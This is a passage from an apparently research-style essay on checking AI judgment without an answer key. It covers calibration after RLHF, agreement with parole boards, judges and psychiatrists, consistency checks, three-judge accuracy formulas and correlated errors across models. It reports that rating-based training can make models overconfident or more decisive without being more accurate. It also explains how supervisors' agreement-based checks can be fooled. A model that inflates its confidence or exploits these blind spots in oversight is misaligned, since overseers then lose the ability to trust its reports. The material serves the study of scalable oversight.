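| Recent threats | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heavy drinking, no record | 10% | 10% | 30% |

This AI is perfectly calibrated against psychiatrists' predictions in all three groups, but measured against what patients do, it is badly overconfident about the first group and too reassuring about the third. A supervisor who has only the psychiatrists' predictions will see no difference between the groups.

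This can happen even if the psychiatrists weren't certain about the first group. Perhaps each of them thought that violence was 60% likely and, when asked for a yes or no, said yes. The model is trained only on these identical answers, so it learns to report near certainty. A developer can avoid this by asking experts for probabilities instead of verdicts. The model would then report about 60%, which is still too high but much closer to the truth.

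General-purpose language models are also trained on text that includes statistics, so their confidence may partly reflect real frequencies. But training on unanimous expert labels would still push it towards 100%.

### Confidence after training on ratings

Language models first learn to predict text, which rewards them for giving each possible next word a realistic probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was well calibrated on one set of exam questions before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant. After that training, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy had risen from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. These models are now very old, so the figures are weak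 evidence about current systems.

The formula for RLHF shows why such training can distort probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and A is right in 70% of such cases. If raters prefer A by the same one-point margin as before, then with β at 3 the model will give A 98% of the time. Its evidence for A hasn't changed, but anyone who judges its confidence by how often it repeats an answer will think the model is almost certain.

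Training can also make an AI express more confidence in words, because raters may like a firm tone. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model that became more decisive, but no better at judging, when trained against an AI judge of moral arguments. Readers can become overconfident too. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the human judges of the reading task more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right after the model had been trained. A developer could instead reward calibration directly by penalizing confident wrong answers, but that again requires knowing which answers were wrong.

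A supervisor can check an AI's confidence on questions with known answers, but this may reveal little about how reliable its confidence is on other questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

If an AI's confidence mostly tracks how widely experts agree, it may be unreliable in fields without outcome feedback. On pharmacology exam questions, where researchers have tested most of what experts agree on, answers given with 90% confidence might be right 90% of the time. The same AI could be 90% confident that each patient in a group will become violent, because psychiatrists mostly agree that they will, and be right about 40% of them. The exam would have measured how reliable expert agreement is in pharmacology. A more useful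 check would include known cases in which nearly all the experts agreed and were wrong. If the AI is as confident in the experts' answers in those cases as in cases where they were right, its confidence is probably tracking agreement.

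## Agreement with experts as a test of AI

A supervisor who has no outcome data can still collect experts' opinions, and the easiest test of an AI is to count how often it agrees with them. Researchers have tested AI this way on parole decisions, prison sentences, mental health advice and plans for AI safety research. Very high agreement is evidence that an AI judges about as well as the experts, but moderate agreement is compatible with almost any level of accuracy.

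### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer, can be high even when one judge ignores the evidence. For example, the New York parole board released about 20% of applicants, so an AI that refused everyone without reading the files would agree with about 80% of the board's decisions.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each judge says yes, then

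κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The AI that refuses everyone gets 0, because pₒ and pₑ are both 80%. Correcting for chance can matter a lot. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other about ChatGPT's responses 71% to 77% of the time. Their kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if chance alone produced 50% agreement, but only 0.17 to 0.34 if it produced 65%.

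For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure agreement between judges with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between the cases, rather than from differences between the judges or from noise. It is close to 1 if the judges give each case nearly the same score, and close to 0 if one judge's score hardly helps to predict another's.

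### One score, many accuracies

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and an AI answers them correctly 90% of the time, with errors independent of the expert's. Both are right in 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 3% (0.3 × 0.1), so they agree in 66%.

A copy of the expert with 34% of its answers flipped at random also agrees with the expert on 66% of cases, but it is right on only about 56% of them (0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34). With other patterns of error, an AI with the same agreement score can be right on as few as 36% of cases or as many as 96%.

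| AI, tested on 100 cases | Agrees with the expert | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats all 30 of the expert's mistakes and adds 34 | 66 | 36 |
| Copies the expert, with 34% of answers flipped at random | 66 | 56 |
| Makes few errors, unrelated to the expert's | 66 | 90 |
| Corrects all 30 of the expert's mistakes and makes 4 others | 66 | 96 |
| Copies the expert perfectly | 100 | 70 |
| Is always right | 70 | 100 |

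Kappa doesn't help here, because if every judge says yes to half the cases, it is 0.32 for all four AIs that score 66. A supervisor who ranked the six AIs by agreement would choose the perfect copy over the AI that is always right.

Agreement with experts is the weakest test of an AI where the experts are least accurate. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the expert's, an AI that becomes 10 points more accurate will agree 4 points more often with an expert who is right 70% of the time, but only 1 point more often with an expert who is right 55% of the time. A supervisor would need thousands of cases to notice a difference that small.

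### Parole boards and judges as the standard

*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compares recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. Such a comparison can measure how closely a model follows current practice, which may be a poor target. Laqueur and Copus estimate that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the arrest rate.

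Two hypothetical AIs each release everyone the New York board released, plus an equal number of the people it refused. One picks the safest of the refused applicants and the other picks the most dangerous. Both agree with the board on 80% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.55, so neither measure distinguishes the better AI from the worse one.

A further difficulty with sentencing studies is that it is unclear what would make a sentence correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and GPT, Gemini and Claude chose in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges', and all the models deviated less from the judges' average than the judges themselves did.

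The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but treats the judges' average as a minimal standard. It reasons that a model that is closer to this average than the judges typically are must also be closer to any plausible truth, which doesn't follow. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by an average of 2.4. A model that always gives 9 years differs from it by only one. But if the offender deserves 4 years, as the most lenient judge believes, the model is wrong by 5 years and the judges by an average of 4.

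The models' consistency still has some value, since an offender's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. But a perfectly consistent model can be too harsh every time.

Another study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), found a strong correlation between the sentences models gave and those courts had imposed. The models were also consistent from run to run and with each other. Agreement with courts is the right test for a defence lawyer who wants to predict what sentence a client will get. However, the correlation is not evidence that the sentence would be fair or would prevent further crime.

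### When the experts disagree

An AI can't agree closely with all the experts if they don't agree with each other. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After spending 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which of four models had written it.

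| Quality | Intraclass correlation, one psychiatrist | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Figures below 0.40 are poor by a common rule of thumb. Active listening had the highest figure of the eight qualities, and it was below 0.40, so a single psychiatrist's ratings were poor on all of them.

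Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries, and later explained that a high score required the AI to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion. Recruiting more psychiatrists would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle which standard an AI should meet.

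Ratings varied most for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where they were about 0.60 points from their average, and least for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.46. Bad advice about suicide can kill someone, so the greater disagreement there is concerning even though the gap is small on a five-point scale.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they had different but defensible clinical philosophies. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third emphasized cultural context. These differences explain the dispute over boundaries well, but they are a less convincing explanation for correctness, which the rating guide defined as conformity with clinical evidence. If two psychiatrists disagree about what the evidence supports, at least one of them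 is probably mistaken.

The low figures may also be partly due to the responses. If all 360 were of similar quality, the intraclass correlation would be low even if the psychiatrists were usually within half a point of each other, because there would be little real variation for the ratings to reflect. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so nobody knows how much their ratings would have changed if they had read it again. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and say that other panels of experts must replicate it before anyone draws broader conclusions.

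### Scores on disputed answers

Disagreement among experts can make a weak AI look like an expert. Many medical tests of AI treat the majority opinion of several doctors as the correct answer. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that the chance of another doctor giving the majority's answer equals the share of doctors who gave it. If doctors split three to two on every case, a new doctor should score about 60%, while someone guessing at random between two answers should score about 50%. If they split nine to one, the new doctor should score about 90%, and the guesser should still score about 50%.

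A low score on disputed cases isn't a sign of incompetence. If 60% of doctors favour the majority answer on each of 100 cases, an equally good doctor has about a one in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of them.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference answers, and three other radiologists and several AI models read the same images. The table gives the F1 scores of these three radiologists and the AI models for spotting medical devices in the chest. A score of 1 means that a reader found every device that most of the five saw and reported no others.

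| Opinion of the five radiologists | Three other radiologists | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 0.98 | About 0.76 |
| Split three to two | 0.72 | About 0.76 |

The models were far behind the radiologists on the clear images and slightly ahead on the disputed ones. An overall score that mixes the two can hide this difference. Earlier work on the same collection of X-rays reported that an AI matched experts, based on scores across five conditions of 0.60 for the AI and 0.62 for radiologists.

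Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately according to how strongly the experts agreed. That deals well with noise, but it gives shared bias more influence. All three commissioners wrongly predicted that police would arrest prisoners 5 and 6, so both cases would fall in the unanimous group. An AI that correctly predicted no arrest would lose marks in the group where the experts' answers look most trustworthy.

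### Judging AI safety research

AI developers may come to rely on AI to decide which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the research proposals that experienced safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

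Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so partners couldn't raise the figure simply by persuading each other. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement rose from 59% to 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

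The final test therefore used only confident judgments, made after discussion, in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 60% of the pairs. Most of the other models were close to 50%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

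Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest-scoring model got about 41%. A model that reliably scored below 50% would tend to prefer the opposite of what the researchers preferred, rather than choosing at random. But with only 92 pairs and nineteen models, one score of 41% could easily be due to chance.

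Some of the models' errors were plain faults. Changing the order of two proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is a mistake whichever proposal is better. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

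It is harder to say whether the models are worse than people at recognizing good research, because they are scored against researchers' preferences rather than results. If those preferences are right 80% of the time, a model that scores 60% and whose errors are unrelated to the researchers' is right about two-thirds of the time. If the preferences are right only 60% of the time, even a perfect judge of research would score 60%. In that case, the researchers could agree with each other 77% of the time only if they shared many of their mistakes. That is possible for ten people recruited from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and the agreement rate alone can't rule it out. The next section discusses what can be learned about several judges' accuracy from their answers.

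The researchers' preferences also mixed facts with values. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views on how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. Another 17% came from misreading the proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

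Some tests score a similar kind of judgment against results. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a model chooses between two directions partway through a long task that an AI agent has already attempted, and the recorded outcome determines which choice was better. The paper also notes that judgments of research ideas often reverse once someone carries them out, so it is risky to treat a 60% match with researchers' preferences as a measure of how well a model judges research.

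### Where agreement is a good test

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) defends expert agreement as a standard. It argues that non-specialists can't judge medical or geopolitical answers well, and that companies can't credibly grade their own products. In its method, senior experts explain how they would evaluate particular AI answers, and staff turn the explanations into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards to new answers, and developers build an automated judge that reproduces those experts' verdicts.

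Goldfarb and colleagues first used the method on AI answers about the news. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts who hadn't written the standards reached an alpha of 0.83 when sorting cited sources into six types, and 0.72 when deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. The automated judge had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.86 against the experts' final verdicts. Its kappa with the experts on spotting bad sources was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two systems that AI coding agents had built without the experts' help.

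The comparison was bound to favour the expert-guided system, because developers had built it to reproduce the panel's definitions, while the coding agents had to invent their own. The comparison shows that capable models don't arrive at the panel's standards unaided, but it doesn't show that those standards are good. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

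They also cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, and suggest that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and law may meet them. This needs checking task by task, because Shanteau lists intelligence analysts and court judges among the experts who perform poorly.

Agreement with experts is a better test of political neutrality than it would be of parole decisions. Whether an answer is neutral depends largely on standards that journalists and editors set for themselves, so there may be no hidden fact for a panel to get wrong. The same is true of whether a chatbot should keep reminding users that it isn't a therapist. A supervisor can reasonably check whether an AI follows professional standards on such questions, but must first decide which group's standards to use. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and caregivers may want something different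 from what psychiatrists want.

Agreement can also be informative on factual questions. With yes-or-no answers, an AI's accuracy can't differ from an expert's by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If they agree on 95% of cases, their accuracy differs by at most 5 percentage points, so a supervisor who is willing to rely on the expert has some reason to rely on the AI. Low agreement can justify rejecting an AI without outcome data if the experts are known to be good. When experts are right on 90% of cases and an AI agrees with them on only half, the AI can be right on at most 60%.

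These limits apply only to averages. If 5% of a clinic's patients are suicidal, an AI could miss all of them and still agree with the psychiatrists on 95% of cases. A supervisor who reads the cases where they disagree would notice that they were all of the same kind, and could then check the files for what the AI had overlooked.

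## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

An answer key is a set of cases whose correct answers a supervisor knows independently of the judges being tested. Without one, a supervisor can still give a judge the same case twice or compare several judges' answers. These comparisons can prove that someone is making mistakes. They can also be used to estimate each judge's accuracy, but only if the judges make their mistakes independently, and an AI trained on experts' judgments is unlikely to make mistakes independently of those experts.

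### Asking the same judge twice

A psychiatrist's risk rating has a stable part, which would be the same at every reading of the file, and a random part, the noise. Reliability, the correlation between two readings, equals the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the stable part. Noise can't track what the patient later does, so only the stable part contributes to validity. If the stable part correlates ρ with the outcome and reliability is r, then

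validity = ρ√r

Since ρ can't exceed 1, validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. Commissioner A's two readings of the ten invented files correlated at 0.60. If that correlation held over thousands of files, A's validity could be at most 0.77, whatever the prisoners went on to do.

This limit is too high to catch many bad judges. A psychiatrist whose two readings correlated at only 0.25 could still have a validity of 0.5, well above the 0.28 of Goldberg's typical clinician. The limit is also wrong if the psychiatrist remembers the first rating and repeats it, because the same noise then appears in both ratings. This problem is extreme for a language model set to give its most probable answer. It will normally repeat itself on an identical file, so its reliability is close to 1 and the limit rules out almost nothing. Rewording the file or reordering the facts makes a better test.

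A judge can also be perfectly reliable by giving every case the same rating. In *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003), the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that doesn't reward this. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio divides how much a judge's ratings vary between cases (discrimination) by how much they vary when the judge rates the same case again (inconsistency). For a judge who rates each case twice, discrimination is twice the variance of the cases' average ratings, and inconsistency is the average variance within each pair of ratings.

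Suppose a recruiter rates four applicants twice, and their averages are 40, 50, 60 and 70. If the two ratings of each applicant differ by 4 points, discrimination is 333 and inconsistency is 8, so the ratio is about 42. If they differ by 20 points, inconsistency is 200 and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Random ratings would give a ratio of around 1, so a recruiter with a ratio of 1.7 may not be responding to the applicants at all.

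Suppose a third recruiter rates applicants by height, using a tape measure. The ratings differ between applicants and barely change on repetition, so the ratio is very high. But if height is unrelated to job performance, the ratings have zero validity. Similarly, a noise-free copy of a parole board would have a higher ratio than any commissioner, even though it repeated all their shared mistakes.

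### Logical checks

A supervisor can also look for contradictions between answers to different questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method in which the supervisor finds questions whose true answers must obey some rule, even though nobody knows those answers, and checks whether the AI's answers obey it. For example, the probability that a patient becomes violent within three months can't be higher than the probability within a year. If an AI reports 40% for three months and 30% for a year, at least one of the figures is off by 5 points or more.

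Fluri and colleagues found such contradictions even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no possibility of castling can't change who should win. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than half a point, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A deliberate search for contradictions found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did. A judge that contradicts itself has therefore made at least one error, but it may still be more accurate than a person.

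The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, to make bail decisions about 1,560 real defendants. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when the researchers made the criminal record worse. This check relies on a view about how bail should work as well as on logic, but few people would defend those decisions. The model was much more consistent about bail than about forecasts of world events, probably because each bail file contained only a few facts. A model can easily apply a simple rule consistently to a few facts, even if the rule is as bad as rating people by height.

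Contradictions might still be a useful statistical sign of inaccuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions whose answers later became known. It measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if an AI gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

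One study used ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight language models. The check that best tracked accuracy tested whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equaled the chance of both. Forecasters that broke this rule more badly tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Other checks did much worse. Contradictions between the forecasts for an event and its opposite had a correlation with inaccuracy of 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

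More capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't show that making a model consistent would make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did better on the targeted checks but did not become reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the ten checks. If a developer trains an AI to pass them, a good score becomes weaker evidence of accuracy.

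### Accuracy from three judges

With three or more judges, a supervisor can also estimate how often each is right. Suppose three judges answer yes or no about the same cases, and the true answer is yes in half of them. Judge 1 is right with probability p₁ whether the true answer is yes or no, and likewise for judges 2 and 3. The crucial assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true answer to a case is fixed, one judge's errors don't help predict another's.

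Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate minus 1, so that it is 0 when the judges agree half the time and 1 when they always agree. Multiplying out gives

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything about judges 2 and 3:

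(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

Everything on the right side of the formula can be calculated without knowing any true answers. Suppose the three judges are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Judges 1 and 2 then agree on 62% of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 74%, so the three values of c are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.48. The formula gives 0.24 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.16. The square root is 0.4, so p₁ is 0.7, which matches judge 1's accuracy. Swapping the judges' places in the formula gives 0.8 and 0.9 for judges 2 and 3.

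The square root could also be −0.4, which would make judge 1 right only 30% of the time. Three judges with accuracies of 30%, 20% and 10% would agree exactly as often as these three, so the supervisor has to assume that most judges do better than chance. That assumption is safe enough in Goldberg's data or in chess, but less safe for a group of cases that the whole profession misunderstands.

The method also needs many cases if the judges are weak. If three judges are each right 55% of the time, any two of them agree on only 50.5% of cases, half a percentage point more than chance. The calculation depends on that half-point, but with 10,000 cases the margin of error on an agreement rate is still about one percentage point.

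Statisticians have developed more general versions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patients' records where nobody knows the true answer, and their method allows more than two possible answers. It starts with a guess at the truth, often the majority's answer, and uses it to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that this process can settle on a poor solution. They instead rank judges using the covariances between their answers, which works even when the two kinds of error have different rates. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating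 the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extended this approach to estimate the accuracies themselves.

A supervisor with only two judges can have both assess two populations, using a method that Hui and Walter published in 1980 for medical tests. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out its assumptions. The condition must be more common in one population than the other, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors must again be conditionally independent. In psychiatry, a clinician and an AI could both assess patients at a secure hospital, where violence is presumably more common, and at an outpatient clinic. But a clinician who knows a patient is in the secure hospital may well be more inclined to predict violence, which would break the assumption of equal error rates.

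### What happens when an AI copies a judge

Now suppose the three judges are a psychiatrist, an AI that copies the psychiatrist exactly, and a second psychiatrist who works independently. All three are right 70% of the time. The first psychiatrist and the AI always agree, so their c is 1. Each agrees with the second psychiatrist on 58% of cases, so the other two values are 0.16. For the first psychiatrist and the AI, the formula gives 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, whose square root is 1, for an estimated accuracy of 100%. For the second psychiatrist, it gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256, whose square root is 0.16, for an estimated accuracy of 58%.

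The calculation looks more objective than treating the first psychiatrist's answers as the truth, but it gives exactly the same figures, because it counts all the agreement between an original and its copy as evidence that both are right.

Even an imperfect copy can distort the estimates. The table shows the formula's estimates when the errors of the first psychiatrist and the AI are partly correlated and all three judges are still right 70% of the time.

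| Correlation between the first psychiatrist's errors and the AI's | Estimated accuracy of both | Estimated accuracy of the second psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 79% | 64% |
| 0.56 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 58% |

Adding more independent-minded judges won't help if they all learned the same mistaken belief. Suppose three psychiatrists are all wrong about the same 20% of cases, and each independently gets 87.5% of the rest right. Each is right 70% of the time overall, but every pair agrees on 82.5% of cases, so the formula estimates each one's accuracy at 90%, in effect counting their shared mistakes as correct answers.

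Parisi and colleagues considered a version of this problem in which a minority of judges form a "cartel" that aims at some target other than the truth. Their method still works when the cartel is small, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. But if a board's commissioners and several AIs trained on its decisions all make the same errors, they form a cartel that is the majority, and the independent judge will look like the unreliable one.

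### Checking for shared errors

With only three judges, a supervisor usually cannot tell from the answers whether the judges are independent. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and because the patterns' frequencies must sum to one, only seven of them can vary freely. The general model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of cases where the truth is yes. It can therefore often fit the data perfectly even when its assumptions, including independence, are false.

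Adding a fourth judge provides some extra information for checking whether the judges' errors are independent, but the usual checks are poor at identifying which judges share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to make the same errors on people with the disease. They fitted 504,000 simulated datasets with a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The most sensitive check detected a problem about 74% of the time. It correctly identified the pair with shared errors only 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 65% of the time.

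The copied psychiatrist example helps explain this odd result. With a third psychiatrist, who is also independent and right 70% of the time, the two independent psychiatrists agree on 58% of cases. But if the model estimates that each is right 58% of the time, it predicts they will agree on only about 51% of cases. Their extra agreement then looks like a sign that they are not independent, while the perfect agreement between the original and the copy looks like perfect accuracy.

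In the simulations, the model's estimate of the share of sick people each of the two dependent tests would detect was typically about 9 percentage points too high, and sometimes as much as 40. The methods can still be useful in medicine. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, another simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. But a psychiatrist and a model of that psychiatrist fail for the same reasons, unlike a blood test and an X-ray. Okkaoglu and colleagues say that analysts should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones depend on each other. For AI, that means finding out whose judgments each model learned from.

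### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Several research groups have tested AI models from different companies on questions with known answers, and the results suggest that a supervisor can't rely on combining such models to get independent judges.

The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. Two models shared more errors if they came from the same company or if both were more accurate.

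Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at roughly 0.65 for typical models from different companies. That figure probably overstates how much the models share, because they are all compared with the same human rating. If the human misjudged a résumé, every model that got it right would appear to have made the same error. But the effect on applicants doesn't depend on who was right. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random.

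Newer and better models still seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used models to judge which of two AI answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The errors of ten judges built from five small, much less accurate models had an average correlation of 0.21. If three judges were right 92% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the three-judge formula would give an accuracy of 97%, which understates their error rate by more than half.

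Researchers often convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time on this task, and a simple majority vote was right 72.0%.

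Some of this correlation could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. But Kohli found that how much people disagreed about each question explained only 7% of the gap between the accuracy of the models' majority vote and the accuracy independent judges would have reached.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth four to six independent judges on these tasks, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had said, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. The result therefore doesn't show that psychiatrists, for example, would be more independent of each other than AI models are.

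In a specialized field, a majority vote of several models can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which model to believe without an answer key.

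Choosing dissimilar models may reduce the problem. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to measure how similar the written answers of 38 models were. The least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Adding small models to a panel could therefore make the leading models' accuracy easier to estimate, even if it made the panel's verdicts worse.

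All of these researchers needed an answer key to measure how correlated the models' errors were. A supervisor in psychiatry or parole doesn't have one, and can only guess whether the errors there are as correlated as they are in law or grammar. The correlation could easily be higher if the models learned from the same clinicians' notes.

### What disagreement can prove

Some methods don't assume independence, but their conclusions are weaker. If two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 30% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 30%, and one of them must have an error rate of at least 15%.

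This argument limits how accurate the safety researchers in the *TASTE* study could have been. They agreed with each other only 53% of the time before their discussions, so if one proposal in each pair was better, their average accuracy on those judgments was at most 76.5%, whatever the right answers were.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general method. A computer goes through every possible count of each kind of true answer, works out which scores the judges could have had, and raises an alarm if at least one judge must have fallen below a required standard. In one example, a group of researchers and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of AI answers. The researchers preferred answer A five times and B ten times, and called ten pairs a tie. GPT-4 preferred A four times and B eighteen times, and called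 three pairs a tie.

If eight of the pairs were really ties, GPT-4 found at most three of them. If fewer were ties, A or B was better in more of the pairs, and one of the judges missed many of those. No possible set of true answers would let both judges reach 70% accuracy on every type of pair. A supervisor who required 70% would therefore know that at least one judge had failed, but not which one.

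The method assumes only that each case has one right answer among the options, so it can be applied to an AI trained on expert judgments as it can to any other judge. But training on the same judgments removes the disagreement the method depends on. If the AI and the experts agree on everything, they could all be right about every case or all be wrong about every case, so the method cannot raise an alarm.

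### Experts who can only rule answers out

A specialist may be unable to say what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't a heart problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments. For each multiple-choice question, a supervisor picks one of the K options at random and asks the specialist in that area whether it is the right answer. When the specialist says no, the supervisor checks whether the AI had avoided that option. If the AI avoids the rejected options in a share q of these cases, its estimated accuracy is

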